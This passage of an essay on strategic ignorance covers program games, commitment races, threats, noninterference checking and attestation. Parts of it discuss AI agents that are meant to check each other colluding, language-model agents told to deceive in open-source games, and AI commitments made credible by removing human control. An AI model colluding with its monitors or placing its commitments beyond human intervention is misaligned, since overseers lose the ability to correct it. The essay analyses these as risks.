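If the robot cooperates less than about 88% of the time, Alice will switch from full trust to partial trust when she simulates it, which costs Bob money. He therefore has a reason not to go below 88%, where Alice can expect to gain 5.9. If simulation costs 2, there is an equilibrium in which Bob submits this robot 92% of the time and otherwise submits one that always steals. Alice simulates about 31% of the time and otherwise gives partial trust without looking. On average she gains 3.4 and Bob gains 17.2, whereas both would get nothing without simulation.

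Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues also combine this game with the password problem. Bob would refuse to deal with Alice if she could predict everything, but both can gain if she can learn only the odds. In this case, reading part of the code would work better than reading all or none of it.

The part of the code an agent reads must still constrain what its counterpart can do. Duclaux and colleagues prove this for programs that receive only partial information about each other. If neither player randomises, and each can always swap their program for one that looks the same to the counterpart but takes whatever action they like, the program game has the same outcomes as the ordinary game. Testing a program on a known list of inputs has this weakness, because its owner could make it behave well on the list and defect on everything else. An agent that leaves some code unread to protect its counterpart's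 secrets has to make sure it still reads the part that would reveal a defection.

### An adviser who knows too much

Access to a well-informed adviser can be as harmful as inspecting the counterpart oneself. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples involving an AI adviser that shares its user's goals and makes no mistakes.

In one game, the user either guesses which of two equally likely states is true or declines to guess. At the same time, an attacker chooses between two actions, called Left and Right. The user's payoff is listed first.

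| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| User guesses correctly | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| User declines to guess | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |
| User guesses wrongly | −10, 0 | −10, 0 |

Without an adviser, guessing is too risky, so the user declines. The attacker's best reply is Right, and the user gets 3. An adviser that knows the state will privately tell it to the user because, whatever the attacker does, a correct guess gets the user 1 more than declining. The attacker expects this and switches to Left, so the user gets only 2. The user would be better off without the adviser, provided the attacker knew there wasn't one.

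In the other example, the information is about the user, who is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the adviser can prove to the attacker which is true. Without the adviser, the attacker doesn't know and makes a minor attack, which gives the user a payoff of 2. If the user is strong, the adviser will prove it, because this prevents any attack and gives the user 3. An attacker who hears nothing therefore concludes that the user is weak and launches a major attack, which gives the user −10. The user's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. Insurers who penalised people for hiding a genetic test result would be reasoning like this attacker.

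If the adviser could commit in advance to saying nothing, the user would get 3 in the first example and 2 in the second, as before. A non-binding promise of silence would not work, because the adviser would want to speak once it had seen the state. Mattsson and colleagues' examples apply to a user deciding whether to connect an agent to an information source that others know about, as well as to agents that inspect each other.

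### What programs and language models have done

The best-known case of programs succeeding without reading each other is a prisoner's dilemma tournament held in 2013 on LessWrong, an online forum. Each entry received its opponent's source code and played one round against every other entry. The announcement, *Prisoner's Dilemma (with visible source code) Tournament*, included a sample program that cooperates only if its opponent would cooperate with a particular program, one that always cooperates. This is a poor test because an opponent could pass it by cooperating with that one program and defecting against everyone else, so a program can easily misjudge an opponent even after reading its code.

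Mennen (2013), in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, reports that the top three of the 21 entries ignored their opponents' code and played at random, with the winner usually defecting. But luck played a large part. Three entries that behaved identically, always cooperating, scored 24, 28 and 26. A commenter ran the tournament another 100 times, and the original top three came third, seventh and sixth on average.

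The two entries that did best in the repeats examined their opponents and mostly defected. One cooperated only with the three programs that always cooperated, and waited nine seconds before defecting against the others. Its author said the delay was meant to make any program that simulated it twice run out of time and lose a point.

None of this suggests that ignoring code encouraged anyone to cooperate. Random players did well because many of the more complicated programs did not recognise them and so did not defect against them. Several participants said that it was difficult to write a program to analyse another, or that they had too little time. For any entrants who ignored the code for these reasons, doing so was rational ignorance, since they were saving effort rather than trying to influence their opponents.

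Language models have since made code much easier to read. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with comments and strategy names removed, and 84% of the time when every name in the code was replaced with a meaningless string. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. Current models are much stronger, so difficulty no longer explains why someone would leave a simple program unread.

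Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had the model Kimi K2 write programs that received the opponent's code. Over ten stages, each agent could see its opponent's previous program and rewrite its own. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoffs honestly, some to use deception where it helped, and the rest only to maximise their payoffs. The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents most often and were the only ones to use feints, but they did not score much better than their opponents. The honest agents relied heavily on defences against exploitation. Both kinds of behaviour depended on each side expecting the other to read its code.

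Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, replaced code with strategies in plain English. The strategies took turns as dictator, either splitting a sum equally with another strategy or keeping it all. A language model read both texts and decided which choice the dictator's text implied. Of nine strategies, the two that ignored the recipient's text came last, with the one that always shared in eighth place and the one that never shared in ninth.

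The strategy that always shared lost money because the others could detect that it would share with any recipient. Only five of the nine strategies, including itself, shared with it. The winner, which shared only with recipients that would share with it, received a share from eight. One strategy penalized this kind of ignorance by refusing to share with any recipient whose decisions did not depend on whom it was dealing with.

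In Jordan and colleagues' experiments, people had the opposite reaction to uncalculating helpers, but those helpers ignored only the cost of helping. A strategy that does not check whom it is helping also helps those who exploit others and gives nobody a reason to treat it well.

Duclaux and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how much programs need to know about each other. They studied eight programs for the prisoner's dilemma, including DupocBot and programs that always cooperate or always defect. When programs could identify each other exactly, both full cooperation and mutual defection were possible in equilibrium. They then simulated populations in which more successful programs became more common, and every population reached full cooperation.

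They next gave each program only an uncertain signal about its opponent. They varied how much of the uncertainty the signal removed, from none to all, and how confident a program had to be before cooperating. When a program had to be 80% confident that it should cooperate with its opponent, every equilibrium led to mutual defection if the signal removed 47% of the uncertainty. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. Programs that needed only 50% confidence could cooperate once the signal removed 14% of the uncertainty, while those that needed certainty had to identify their opponents exactly.

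These thresholds depend on the eight programs chosen and on an assumption about two pairings whose outcomes are not fully proved. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still led to full cooperation, but not at a single threshold. The results suggest that programs can cooperate while leaving much unread, but that a small further loss of information may end cooperation completely. Duclaux and colleagues are mainly concerned that AI agents meant to check each other might collude, in which case overseers would want to keep the agents' transparency to each other below the threshold.

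None of these studies gave agents a separate choice not to look in a game where refusing could benefit them. The tournament's entrants came closest. They could write programs that ignored the other's code, and any opponent could see this, but a visible refusal has no strategic value in the prisoner's dilemma. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave every program the other's code, Glass wrote the strategies that ignored their counterparts, and Duclaux and colleagues set the level of transparency themselves. In the simulation games, Alice can choose whether to look, but those results are theorems about ideal players.

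A better test would let language models play the commitment game or the joint project with the option to give up access to the other agent's code before that agent acted. As in Copenhagen, the other agent would learn of the refusal in some sessions and not in others. In the commitment game, models that understood the value of refusing access should refuse more often when the other agent would find out. In the joint project, the second agent would also need a way to confirm that the first had not kept a copy of the code, since a hidden copy would be worth another 100.

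## Committing before learning what the other has committed to

An agent that reads a counterpart's code may find that the counterpart has already committed, and may then have little choice but to give way. The game of Chicken shows why an agent might prefer not to read the code, and what can happen when both agents have that preference. Two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or drive straight. The table gives one set of payoffs, with A's first.

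| | B swerves | B drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A drives straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. If A throws the steering wheel out of the window and B sees this, B can either swerve and get −1 or drive straight and get −10, so B swerves and A gets 1.

If B is wearing a blindfold and A knows it, throwing out the wheel cannot change what B does, so A has no reason to do it. The drivers then in effect choose at the same time. In one equilibrium, each drives straight 10% of the time and averages −0.1. In the other two, one driver always swerves and the other always drives straight. B gets at least −1 in all three, so B is never worse off blindfolded than watching the wheel fly out. As in the demand game, refusing to look takes away the other side's advantage in moving first.

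B could go further and drive straight on while blindfolded. If A is watching the road, A has to swerve and B gets 1. But A can do the same. If two drivers who both watch would both swerve, the payoffs are the same as in the table above, with "watch" in place of "swerve" and "press on blind" in place of "drive straight". Deciding whether to look is therefore another game of Chicken.

Pressing on blind is the better choice if the chance that the other driver is doing the same is below 10%. A driver who puts that chance at 5% expects a payoff of 0.45 from pressing on and −0.05 from watching. If both drivers make this estimate, both press on and crash.

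*Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"* retells a gentler example from Schelling, in which two parachutists land far apart in the mountains and have to meet. One has a radio that can send but not receive, so that parachutist announces a position and stays there, and the other does all the climbing. In the retelling, the one who stayed put had broken the radio on purpose. If both had done so, each would have sat waiting for the other.

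### Threats that never arrive

Refusing to hear threats deters people from making them only if they know the threats will not get through. Schelling gives the example of soldiers sent to put down a riot. Soldiers from elsewhere are harder to intimidate than local police, who have to go on living among the rioters. He advises the soldiers to avoid eye contact and act as if they cannot tell the rioters apart, so that the crowd can see its threats are not getting through. Otherwise a rioter might make a threat, wrongly think the soldiers had understood it, and feel obliged to carry it out.

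The same reasoning explains why a motorist might avoid eye contact with a traffic policeman. If the motorist plainly sees the policeman's signal and ignores it, the policeman has little choice but to write a ticket. A motorist who never looked may seem merely stupid, so the policeman can let him go without one.

Matters are worse when the threatener cannot tell whether the message arrived. Suppose an extortionist demands 100 from a company and has irrevocably committed to doing 300 of damage if the company doesn't pay. The attack would cost the extortionist 20. The company would pay if it got the message, but the extortionist cannot tell a refusal from a lost message and would attack in either case.

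| Chance that the message arrives | Extortionist's expected gain from threatening | What the extortionist does | Company's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | Threatens | 100 |
| 50% | 40 | Threatens | 200 |
| 20% | 4 | Threatens | 260 |
| 10% | −8 | Does nothing | 0 |

At first, becoming harder to reach makes the company worse off, because the extortionist still finds the threat worth making and carries it out more often. The company is safe only if the chance that the threat reaches it falls below one in six and the extortionist knows this. Schelling similarly warns that the risk of both sides committing themselves is greater when communication is possible but unreliable.

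Refusing to listen protects only against someone who would rather not carry out the threat. Some threateners will act even when they are sure nobody heard them. If the extortionist has other victims in mind, and making an example of this company is worth 30, the attack brings a net gain of 10. Refusing to listen then costs the company 300, when it could have paid 100.

The ignorance also has to last. A family that ignores a kidnapper's first letter may open the second, and the kidnapper can count on this. Schelling suggests that kidnapping might become unprofitable if a law required the immediate confinement of the victim's friends and relatives, since the kidnapper would have nobody to send a demand to. He admits that such a law may be impractical.

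### The argument that advanced agents will race to commit

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) that advanced AI systems could end up like the two blindfolded drivers. His argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to any credible threat unless it has a reputation to protect.

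Kokotajlo's first premise is that these agents gain by committing early. Whoever learns of a commitment adapts to it, so the agent that commits first can set the terms. AI systems may also be able to bind themselves more easily than people can, since they might only have to change their own code.

His second premise is that committing early means committing in ignorance. "Early" here refers to how little an agent has learned, not to clock time. An agent that works out by reasoning what its counterpart will commit to is in effect in the same position as one that has seen the commitment made. To stay ahead, it has to commit before it has thought much about the counterpart, and perhaps about bargaining at all.

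The third premise is that commitments made in ignorance can be incompatible. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each commit early on to punishing anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, while the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, these commitments lock them into all-out war.

The two solutions are respectable definitions of a fair deal. Nash's picks the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. Kalai and Smorodinsky's gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose two agents have 90 hours of computing time to divide, and the first can use all of it but the second only 45 hours.

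| Rule | First agent | Second agent | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 45 | 45 | 45 × 45 is the largest possible product |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 60 | 30 | Each gets two-thirds of its maximum |

If the first agent has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and the second to Nash's, the first demands 60 hours and the second demands 45, for a total of 105. Each sees the other's demand as bullying and is committed to punishing it, although neither set out to exploit anyone.

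Kokotajlo presents this as a danger worth preparing for, though he says he isn't certain it is a big problem. The first premise seems the weakest. A commitment helps only if the counterpart learns of it and gives way, so committing gains nothing against someone known not to look. It is also unsafe against someone who may already have committed. Schelling pointed out that the fear of both sides committing is a deterrent, and in the game of Chicken above, a 10% chance of this is enough to remove the advantage.

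Kokotajlo argues that agents may commit before they are clever enough to see the disaster coming. An agent that commits in a hurry must rely on its early beliefs about others, which may be badly wrong. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that an AI agent's commitment may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene. People who use such agents and want the benefits of commitment therefore have a reason to hand over control, which makes it harder to stop two agents whose commitments clash.

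### Acting as if one had not learned

Some decision theorists think an agent can have the benefits of commitment without committing in advance. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning anything about its situation. *Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* illustrates the idea with blackmail. A near-perfect predictor knows an embarrassing secret and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays $100. Making the threat costs the predictor a little, so it would not have bothered if it had expected the victim to refuse.

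Anyone choosing a policy before a threat is made would choose never to pay, because that policy keeps the threat from being made. An updateless agent therefore refuses to pay even after a threat arrives, when paying may look like the better choice, and even though it never promised to refuse.

This is close to refusing to open the letter, since in both cases the threat doesn't change what the target does. But an updateless agent can read the letter and use whatever else is in it. In the card game, an updateless Ann could look at the card and still name a colour at random, so looking would do no harm as long as Ben knew she was updateless.

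For this reason Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped develop this approach to decision theory, denies that an updateless agent would ever need to stay ignorant. He was responding to *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), in which Martín Soto argues that updatelessness has a serious drawback. Soto agrees that such an agent can learn whatever it likes, but says it has to decide beforehand which information can affect its actions.

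Soto describes this as a trade-off between learning and protection from exploitation. A driver who always watches the other and responds will never crash, but anyone who knows this will drive straight at them, leaving them with −1 every time. Always pressing on prevents this, but relies entirely on an early belief about other drivers. Suppose the driver believes there is a 5% chance of meeting someone else who presses on. If that is right, pressing on earns an average of 0.5 more than watching. If the true chance is 50%, pressing on averages −4.5 and watching −0.5, so the driver loses an average of 4 by ignoring the evidence.

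Soto argues that an agent cannot escape the problem by learning everything first and then deciding what to use. If that decision depends on everything the agent has learned, a counterpart can exploit the dependence. If it does not, the agent is relying on its early beliefs again.

A commenter on Soto's post proposed a compromise in which an agent changes its policy in response to its own reasoning but not to its observations. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto objects that others might still commit before thinking and exploit an agent they expected to reason its way into giving in. He accepts that most reasoning may be safe in practice, but sees no general rule for identifying the exceptions. An agent could perhaps reduce the risk by studying bargaining in general while putting off thinking about what particular counterparts will do. This temporary strategic ignorance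 would work only if the agent could tell in advance which thoughts to postpone.

### Ways out of the race

One reply to Kokotajlo is that the better predictor will win anyway. An agent that is good at predicting others can see which commitments would clash and make only the safe ones, so it has less need to hurry. This assumes that the agent does not give way to whatever it predicts. A crude agent that will fight unless it gets most of the prize can exploit a cleverer one that foresees this and yields. Similarly, the row player in the commitment game lost half its payoff because it could simulate the other player.

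Soto also doubts that greater intelligence will make agreement easy. A more intelligent agent finds it easier to beat a human at Go, but no easier to beat a copy of itself. When all sides become more capable, they get better at finding ways to cooperate and ways to take a little more than their share.

A capable agent could refuse to reward bullying. Another comment on Soto's post suggests that a driver who finds the other committed to going straight should sometimes go straight too, often enough for the other to regret the commitment. With the payoffs above, 10% of the time is enough, because the committed driver then averages −0.1, less than the 0 that each would get if both swerved. Carrying out this policy lowers the resisting driver's own payoff from −1 to −1.9, so it makes sense only if potential bullies learn of it before they commit. Against a driver who threw out the wheel without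 finding out who was coming, it only causes more crashes.

Another reply is that commitments can be conditional. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that each have a default plan and a renegotiation rule. The programs first compute the outcome if all follow their defaults. Each rule then selects an outcome that is at least as good for everyone as that one. If all the rules select the same outcome, the programs carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their defaults.

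The two agents with 90 hours to divide could avoid their war this way if, for example, both rules replaced it with a coin toss between the two divisions. But they would still fight if one rule selected the coin toss and the other an equal split. The reply depends on the rules matching and the programs being able to read each other, so an agent that refuses to look at its counterpart's code can't avoid war this way.

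*Boomerang* proposes keeping commitments revocable until a deadline. Agents register their commitments with a shared mechanism. Before the deadline, each agent sends the mechanism a scrambled message that fixes its final decision to keep or withdraw its commitment without revealing that decision. The agents reveal their decisions only after the deadline. Each agent therefore has a last chance to withdraw, and gains nothing by having committed early.

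This would prevent a crash that happens only because neither driver knew the other had also committed. But each still has to make the final decision without seeing the other's, which puts them back in ordinary Chicken. The protocol also assumes that neither agent can bind itself more quickly outside the protocol.

A third reply is that agents may share a bargaining rule. If both agents dividing computing time used Nash's rule, each would demand 45 hours and their demands would not conflict. But the first agent does better under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule and the second under Nash's, so they have to bargain over which rule to use. Soto says he has seen no convincing argument that most very capable agents would arrive at the same idea of fairness.

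Even a shared rule is not enough if the agents disagree about the facts. Suppose both use the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, but the second agent believes it could use 60 hours while the first believes the second could use only 45. The second will then demand 36 hours and the first 60, for a total of 96, which is still more than the 90 available. The second agent also has a reason to exaggerate how much it could use.

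Agents who cannot agree on a division can end up worse off if they agree to make conflict less destructive. Suppose the drivers in Chicken fit bumpers that cut each one's loss in a crash from 10 to 2. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each drives straight 50% of the time instead of 10%. They crash 25% of the time instead of 1%, and their average payoff falls from −0.1 to −0.5.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, try to avoid this by improving the game's outcomes without changing its strategic structure. The players commit to playing a "token game", whose moves have no direct effect, and to taking real actions that depend on its result. Because the structure is the same, the players should expect to play the token game as they would have played the original, but its outcomes are better for both. They can therefore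 agree to the change even if they disagree about who would have won the original game.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also consider players who can destroy some of their own payoff, pay each other, or take out insurance-like contracts with an outsider, any of which might allow such improvements in more games. The approach assumes that the players can make credible joint commitments and will treat the two games alike. They must also agree before either is bound to the original conflict, so the approach can't help an agent that has already committed without inspecting its counterpart.

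## Proving that one has not looked

An agent that refuses to read its counterpart's commitments gains from refusing only if the counterpart believes that it hasn't read them. The same is true of the small company that turns down the report and the helper who leaves the envelope shut. Any of them could look in secret and deny it.

### The case for looking in secret

Secret looking is never worse than not looking, and sometimes better. Someone who looks without the counterpart noticing can still do whatever they would have done in ignorance, and the counterpart behaves the same either way. Good's result for the lone decision-maker therefore applies. Pavan and Tirole (2022) state in *Expectation Conformity in Strategic Cognition* that more information about the game never hurts a player as long as the other players' strategies stay fixed. Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues conclude in *The Zoo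 of Models of Deliberate Ignorance* that standard economic models cannot meaningfully produce deliberate ignorance, because anyone could look at free data privately.

A counterpart therefore has no reason to believe a bare promise not to look. In the envelope game, for example, when the chance of a high cost is 1/2, a helper whom the partner accepts expects a payoff of 2 from keeping the envelope shut and 3 from opening it secretly.

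Suppose the partner has a probability d of discovering a secret look before deciding whether to stay. A helper who gets caught is rejected and receives 0, so the expected payoff from looking secretly is 3(1 − d). This is less than the payoff of 2 from honesty only if d is above 1/3. The threshold rises as high costs become more common.

| Chance of a high cost | Payoff from not looking | Payoff from undetected looking | Chance of detection needed |
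|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 | 33% |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 46% |
| 0.65 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 54% |

A helper who often has to give up a lot to help gains little from honest cooperation and so has less to lose from rejection. The partner therefore needs the best detection in the cases where a helper who secretly looks would do the most damage.

If evidence of looking emerges only after the helper has acted, the partner can no longer avoid the harm by leaving, but a penalty can still deter the helper from looking. At a chance of 1/2, the helper gains 1 by looking secretly, so the penalty times the chance of detection has to exceed 1. With a 10% chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed 10.

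The partner doesn't need proof from every helper, because some may be too scrupulous to look secretly or may have no opportunity. If the partner gains 6 from each honest helper and loses 3 from each one who secretly looks, the partner should stay when more than a third of helpers are honest. But if all helpers can look unnoticed and care only about their own payoff, none will be honest and the partner should leave. Most second movers in Copenhagen looked when first movers could not see their choice.

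### Restraint that needs no proof

A player who cannot prove that they haven't looked may still have no reason to look, because they gain nothing by confirming what they already expect. An equal split therefore remains an equilibrium of the demand game even when the first mover cannot tell whether the second has looked. A second mover who looked would find the expected demand of 50 and still ask for 50.

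Kovařík and colleagues prove a general version of this for simulation. An equilibrium of the original game remains an equilibrium when one player becomes able to simulate the other, provided that simulating costs at least as much as the information would be worth in that equilibrium. One can make the same comparison for other kinds of looking.

| What the player leaves unread | Gain from a secret look if everyone expects restraint |
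|---|---|
| A demand of 50 in the demand game | 0 |
| The column player's choice in the commitment game | 0 |
| The cost of helping in the envelope game, at a chance of 1/2 | 1 |
| The right technical solution in the procurement example | 1 |
| The partner's password in the joint project | 100 |

In the first two cases the unread item is a choice that the player can predict, so restraint can hold even if looking is free. In the other cases the player cannot predict the unread item, so restraint holds only if looking costs at least as much as the player gains by it. For the password, that cost must be at least 100.

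Even predictable choices give only weak protection, because a player who gains nothing by looking can still look without loss. If the first mover asks for 60 one time in ten, perhaps by mistake, a second mover who looks can ask for 40 on those occasions instead of getting nothing, an average gain of 4. A first mover who suspects that the second mover will look has a reason to ask for more, which gives the second mover a further reason to look.

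Pavan and Tirole study how such expectations can be self-fulfilling. In one of their models, two players have private evidence about an unknown quantity, and each can spy on the other's evidence. For a given amount of spying by the target, a player gains more from spying when the target expects it, whether the players want their actions to be similar or different. If they want similar actions, a target who expects a spy relies more on its own evidence, knowing that the spy will follow, and this makes the evidence more useful to the spy. If they want different actions, the target relies less on that evidence, so the spy can use it without acting too much like the target.

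Suspicion can also harm the person suspected, as in a trading problem that Pavan and Tirole describe. For example, a house is equally likely to be sound, and worth 100 to buyers, or damaged, and worth 20. The seller can secretly commission a survey for 30 and then show the result or hide it. Buyers pay whatever they believe the house is worth.

| What buyers believe | Price if the seller shows nothing | Gain from a survey, before its cost | What the seller does | Seller's average payoff |
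|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seller has no survey | 60 | 20 | Does not commission one | 60 |
| The seller has a survey | 20 | 40 | Commissions one | 30 |

Each belief turns out to be correct. Buyers who suspect a survey treat silence as bad news, so the seller has to commission one to have any chance of a good price. Tirole (2015), in *Cognitive Games and Cognitive Traps*, calls this a cognitive trap because there are two equilibria, and those who acquire the information would be better off in the one where they acquire less. The seller can't escape by denying that there is a survey, since a seller with a bad result would say the same. If the survey cost less than 20, the seller would commission one even when buyers suspected nothing, and buyers would believe a refusal only if the seller could prove it.

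### Checking how a program uses a secret

Readable code looks like a way to supply that proof. Before granting a program access to a secret, the secret's owner could read the program's code. The owner would only need to establish that nothing the program does depends on the secret, even if it opens the file containing it.

Computer scientists call this property noninterference. According to *Abstract Certification of Global Non-Interference in Rewriting Logic* (2010), Goguen and Meseguer formalised it. For a program P with a public input L and a secret input H, it requires that

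P(L, H₁) = P(L, H₂) for all L, H₁ and H₂

where P(L, H) is everything that outsiders can observe about the program's behaviour. *Predicate Pairing for Program Verification* (2017) gives a short example of a program that fails:

```
while high >= 1:
    high = high - 1
    low = high
```

The variable `high` is secret and `low` is public. If `low` starts at 7 and `high` at 3, the loop runs until both are 0. If `high` starts at 0, the loop never runs and `low` stays at 7. Anyone who sees the final value of `low` can therefore tell whether the secret was at least 1. Another program in the same paper uses a secret harmlessly. It adds a number computed from the secret to a public variable, then subtracts the same number, computed in a different way.

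In the envelope game, noninterference would be as good as ignorance. If the helper's program acted the same way whatever the envelope contained, it could not single out the high-cost cases, so the partner would not care whether it opened the envelope. The partner would only have to check that the program always cooperated.

Noninterference is a property of pairs of runs, as *Specification and Verification of Side Channel Declassification* (2009) explains, so watching the program run once cannot establish it. One common method, self-composition, joins the program to a copy of itself with renamed variables. The checker then tries to prove that the two copies always produce the same public output when given the same public input, even if their secrets differ.

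No method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it leaks a secret. For any program Q, one can write a second program that runs Q and then prints the secret. The second program leaks the secret only if Q finishes. A perfect leak checker could therefore be used to determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in the 1930s.

The owner can get around this by accepting only programs that are easier to check. *Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) proves that, for simple programs whose variables can only be true or false, checking noninterference is equivalent to checking that a logical formula has no solution. A computer can always settle that question, although it may take a very long time.

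A type system is usually faster. It labels each variable as secret or public and rejects code that might let a secret reach a public variable. But it also rejects some harmless programs, including the one that adds and subtracts the same number, because it doesn't detect that the two numbers are equal. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015) describes theorem proving as much more precise, with no false alarms. *Compositional Non-Interference for Fine-Grained Concurrent Programs* (2019) combines the two approaches, using types for the routine parts of a program and manual proofs for the rest. The proof assistant Coq has checked its framework.

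The would-be inspector can write the proof, which is the hard part, and the owner only has to run a proof checker. If the owner refuses access to every program without a valid proof, no leaking program will get access, despite the impossibility result. The owner will also turn away some harmless programs.

The proof covers only what it lists as observable by outsiders. A program might produce the same output for every secret but take longer for some than for others. In the 2013 tournament, for instance, one entry's nine-second delay revealed something about its opponents' code, and an owner who checked only the final action would have missed this.

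Strict noninterference can also rule out a useful inspection. *Model Counting Modulo Theories* points out that a password checker violates it, because whether the checker accepts a guess depends on the stored password. An owner who wants the inspector to learn something has to specify which information may get out and check that nothing else does. In the joint project, the second player's plans could get out, but not the password.

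### When both sides have secrets

The inspector may have its own reasons to keep its program private. A purchasing program, for example, might contain the highest price its owner would pay, and a supplier who read it could charge exactly that price.

The buyer can solve this by separating the procedure from the private data. The supplier can read the procedure, which might be "compare the supplier's price with the limit, and buy if the price is lower", but the limit is kept in a sealed file. The supplier can then check, without knowing the limit, that the decision does not depend on the supplier's confidential costs for any possible limit.

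The separation fails if the private data can act as instructions. If the sealed file contains a neural network, the supplier learns almost nothing from seeing a procedure that feeds everything to the network and acts on its output. The supplier could instead insist that the procedure never pass the confidential costs to the network. A company that negotiates through a language model could publish the software that selects which documents the model receives, and keep the model and its instructions private. Checking this software would be far easier than working out what a network with billions of parameters might do with a document.

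### What the code alone cannot show

Reading a program does not reveal whether it is the one that will run. Kovařík and colleagues warn that the other party might supply fake source code or change the code after sharing it.

The usual remedy is remote attestation. Some processors can run a program in a protected area called a trusted execution environment, or enclave, and use a key held in the hardware to sign a report identifying the program. The owner of a secret releases it only if the report matches the code the owner has read.

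The owner then has to trust the hardware instead of the inspector, and recent attacks show that this trust can be misplaced. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's system that lets whoever controls the host machine read and change protected memory or forge valid attestation reports. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used a small, cheap device to block some writes to a server's memory. The processor then reads old data as if it were new, because the encryption keeps memory confidential but does not show that it is current. They used this to forge attestation reports on Intel's TDX system.

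Such attacks are especially worrying for strategic ignorance because the party that promises not to look may own the machine, and it has the strongest reason to tamper with it. A cloud provider, by contrast, may have no interest in its customers' secrets. The two sides could put the machine with a neutral host, but they would both have to trust that host.

A genuine attestation report can also come from a different machine than the one the client is connected to. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden into the protocol that links attestation to an encrypted connection. The protocol focuses on whether the software is intact, not on where the server is, so an attacker can show the client a genuine server's report and divert the connection to a compromised machine. The researchers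 tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this attack.

A sound attestation is useful only if the counterpart responds to it sensibly. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested this with ten language models. Each model played an agent selling an invention and answered a question from a buyer's agent. Another model then scored, from 0 to 1, how much of the invention the answer disclosed.

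| What the seller's agent learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The negotiation is not in an enclave | 0.30 |
| The negotiation is in an enclave, with no evidence | 0.45 |
| The negotiation is in an enclave, and the attestation passes | 0.47 |
| The negotiation is in an enclave, but the attestation fails | 0.09 |

All ten models disclosed less after a failed attestation than after the claim alone. After a successful attestation, seven disclosed more and three disclosed less. On average, the unsupported claim had nearly as much effect as the claim with proof, which is a serious weakness if the other side might be lying. The results suggest that these models gave too much weight to unsupported claims and too little to proof, although the experiment did not use a real enclave and disclosure is only an indirect measure of what a model believed about its surroundings.

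### Copies, earlier looks and later looks

An attestation report covers one program on one machine. It can't show that no other program has read a copy of the same file.

Proving ignorance is harder than proving knowledge because a person who knows something can always act as if they didn't. Someone can prove that they know a password by entering it, but entering a wrong one doesn't show that they don't know it. Convincing evidence of ignorance therefore has to address how the information could have reached the person and what prevented it from doing so.

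The owner can restrict access by encrypting the secret so that only an attested program can open it. Copies of the encrypted file are then useless to any other program. This works only for information that others don't already have. If an agent's source code is public, anyone can simulate it on another computer, and no report from an enclave will show that they haven't. The agent would have to keep something out of the public code, such as a password that it generates later.

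Cryptographers have found a way to prove ignorance in a narrow set of cases. In 2018, Apoorvaa Deshpande and Yael Kalai defined a "proof of ignorance", which lets someone create a mathematical puzzle and prove that they don't know its solution. Roughly, the creator has to build the puzzle from random numbers they didn't choose, so they can't start from a solution and work backwards, and solving the finished puzzle would take an impractical amount of computation. But the information that people choose not to inspect is rarely the solution to a newly made puzzle. The method can't prove that a negotiator hasn't read an existing letter, and it doesn't stop someone else from supplying the puzzle's solution later.

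A promise not to look later is easier to support, because the person making it can destroy the information. In 2010, Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed a way to test whether a small device has erased its memory. The verifier sends enough random data to fill the memory, then asks for the data back. Random data cannot be compressed, so a device with 16 megabytes of memory that secretly keeps a 1-megabyte file has room for only 15 megabytes of the verifier's data and will fail the test. The verifier has to know exactly how much memory the device has and cut the device off from any other storage. This may be feasible for a sensor or a smart card, but not for an agent running in a data centre.

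Quantum physics allows a stronger guarantee. In 2020, Anne Broadbent and Rabib Islam described a form of encryption in which the sender encodes a message in quantum particles and holds back the key. The recipient can measure the particles in a way that destroys the message and produces a certificate for the sender. A recipient who has produced a valid certificate cannot recover the message, even with the key. This is impossible with an ordinary encrypted file because the recipient could keep a copy, whereas nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state.

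This is close to what a strategically ignorant negotiator needs. A negotiator who received a rival's demand in this form could permanently give up the ability to read it and prove that they had. But the rival would have to encode the demand this way, both would need quantum equipment, and the negotiator must not have the key before deleting the message. The certificate does not cover ordinary copies of the demand, so a rival who feared a leak would still have to trust everyone else who had seen it.

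### Agents that can forget

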